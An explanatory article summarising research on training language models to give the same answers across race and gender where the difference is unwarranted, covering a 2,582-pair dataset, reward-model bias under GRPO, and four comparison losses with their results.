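A model can also go wrong by treating people alike when their personal details should change the answer. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. For example, the military draft in the United States applies to men but not to women. They tested ten models and found that existing methods for reducing bias may backfire on such questions.

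Researchers at Meta tried to train for the cases where a difference is unwarranted without losing the others. Demir, Shen and colleagues, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, collected 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention a black or white person, or a woman or a man. One language model wrote the pairs and another labelled them, following a policy developed with experts:

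- **Invariant** (1,737 pairs): both prompts should get the same advice, in the same tone and depth. An example is a request for cooking instructions.
- **Dependent** (379 pairs): the correct content differs, as with a request for notable female or male filmmakers, or a health question where sex changes the risk.
- **Agnostic** (466 pairs): a tailored answer and a neutral one are both acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

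Garg and colleagues' asymmetric counterfactuals would count as dependent. The researchers acknowledge that people can dispute where these lines fall.

### Why reinforcement learning widened the gap

The researchers started with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned people. The fine-tuned model treated the groups much alike but wasn't very helpful. They then trained this model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and training made the above-average answers more likely. The answers became more helpful, but the differences between groups grew.

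To see why, the researchers had the reward model score identical answers under both prompts of a pair. Scores were about 0.24 higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man. That difference has no effect in GRPO, which compares answers only with others to the same prompt. But answers also scored higher under the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. Tailoring an answer to the group therefore raised its reward, and the model learned to do it.

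After this training, a question about finding a Medicare plan for a "white grandma" got general advice, while the same question about a "black grandma" got advice about "culturally competent" support and disparities in care.

### Four ways to compare the answers

Ordinary GRPO never compares the two prompts in a pair, so Demir and colleagues tried four ways to compare them. Let *x* and *x*′ be the two prompts, *y* and *y*′ answers to them, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the reward for answering *x* with *y*.

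At each point in an answer, Response Matching penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same preceding text. It therefore also penalises harmless differences in wording, such as a change of pronoun.

Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and takes the average:

½[*r*(*x*, *y*) + *r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))].

Here τ is a program that swaps the demographic words, so "she" becomes "he". An answer that scores well only under its own prompt gets a lower average. But the average doesn't penalise the gap itself, so an answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with scores of 5 and 5.

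Reward Expectation Matching does. It adds a loss of

½(μ − μ′)²,

where μ and μ′ are the average rewards for the answers to each prompt. In practice, it adjusts the reward of every answer. Suppose the answers to *x* score 1 point higher on average than those to *x*′, and the adjustment has a weight of 0.1. An answer to *x* that scores 2 points above the others in its group then loses 0.2, while an equally outstanding answer to *x*′ gains 0.2.

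This method can fail because rewards under different prompts may not be on the same scale. If the reward model adds one point to every answer under the male prompt, the method finds a gap of 1 even when the answers are equivalent, and pushes the model to give men worse answers and women better ones.

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes that problem by making each comparison under a single prompt. Its loss is

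½(E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − E[*r*(*x*, τ(*y*′))])² + ½(E[*r*(*x*′, *y*′)] − E[*r*(*x*′, τ(*y*))])²,

where E is the average over answers. Under the female prompt, for example, it compares answers written for a woman with answers written for a man after swapping the gendered words. The extra point now applies to neither set, and under the male prompt it applies to both, so it cancels.

### What the training achieved

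The main runs trained only on invariant pairs. All the methods reached a similar reward on prompts that mention no demographic group, so the added objectives reduced general quality little, if at all.

DiscrimEval measures whether yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, depend on the person's group. Ordinary GRPO ended with the largest gap between groups on this test and the lowest accuracy on the Difference Awareness questions that require equal treatment. The four methods slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it. With Reward Expectation Matching, the DiscrimEval gap still ended far above its starting value.

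For open-ended answers, three language models judged whether the advice, the tone and the assumptions about the person's abilities would have been the same for the other group, and whether the answer commented needlessly on race or gender. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four criteria, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching had the highest overall score. However, agreement between the judges was only fair. Each judge also read only one answer and had to imagine its counterpart, so the scores are better evidence of whether answers look tailored than of how much the two answers differ.

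### Matching wording and matching reward

Response Matching did well on the forced-choice tests but much worse on open-ended answers. A model trained this way mostly listed ordinary duties when asked about the role of a "male change management executive". When asked about a "female" one, it added "gender expertise" and claimed that women have "stronger empathy".

A forced choice depends on one token, and the method compares the probabilities for exactly that token. In a long answer, small differences can accumulate over hundreds of tokens. Suppose the female prompt adds a 1% chance, at every token, of starting a remark about gender. Over 300 tokens, the chance of at least one such remark is 95%. Yet the average difference in next-token probabilities would be at most 0.005 on the study's measure, less than the 0.007 recorded for the two answers about executives. Once the remark is part of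 the preceding text, the model may continue it in the same way under either prompt, so the penalty on the rest of the paragraph may be small.

Matching rewards involves scoring whole answers, so it can detect a paragraph of stereotypes while allowing different wording. But two quite different sets of answers can earn the same average reward, so the method can miss differences between them. With the transformed version, some answers still contained needless comments or disclaimers about race or gender.

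### Did answers that should differ still differ?

The researchers tested the main-run models' open-ended answers only on invariant pairs, so those results can't show whether such a model would still give women and men different advice about cancer screening.

A separate experiment also trained on dependent pairs. It applied Reward Symmetrization or Transformed Reward Expectation Matching only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the dependent ones. The loss had no term to push the answers in a dependent pair apart, because there is no single correct way for them to differ.

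On dependent pairs, the judges' scores fell with ordinary GRPO but stayed close to their starting level with both methods. Models trained with either method used relevant demographic information as much as the model trained with ordinary GRPO. On agnostic pairs, both methods scored higher than ordinary GRPO, whether the judges looked for tailored answers or neutral ones.

The forced-choice results were less encouraging. Ordinary GRPO and Reward Symmetrization improved accuracy on Difference Awareness questions that require different treatment, but Transformed Reward Expectation Matching remained less accurate than both. It kept its accuracy on questions that require equal treatment, while the other two methods became less accurate. In this mixed training, the DiscrimEval gap grew to the same size with all three methods, so the advantage over ordinary GRPO on that test disappeared.
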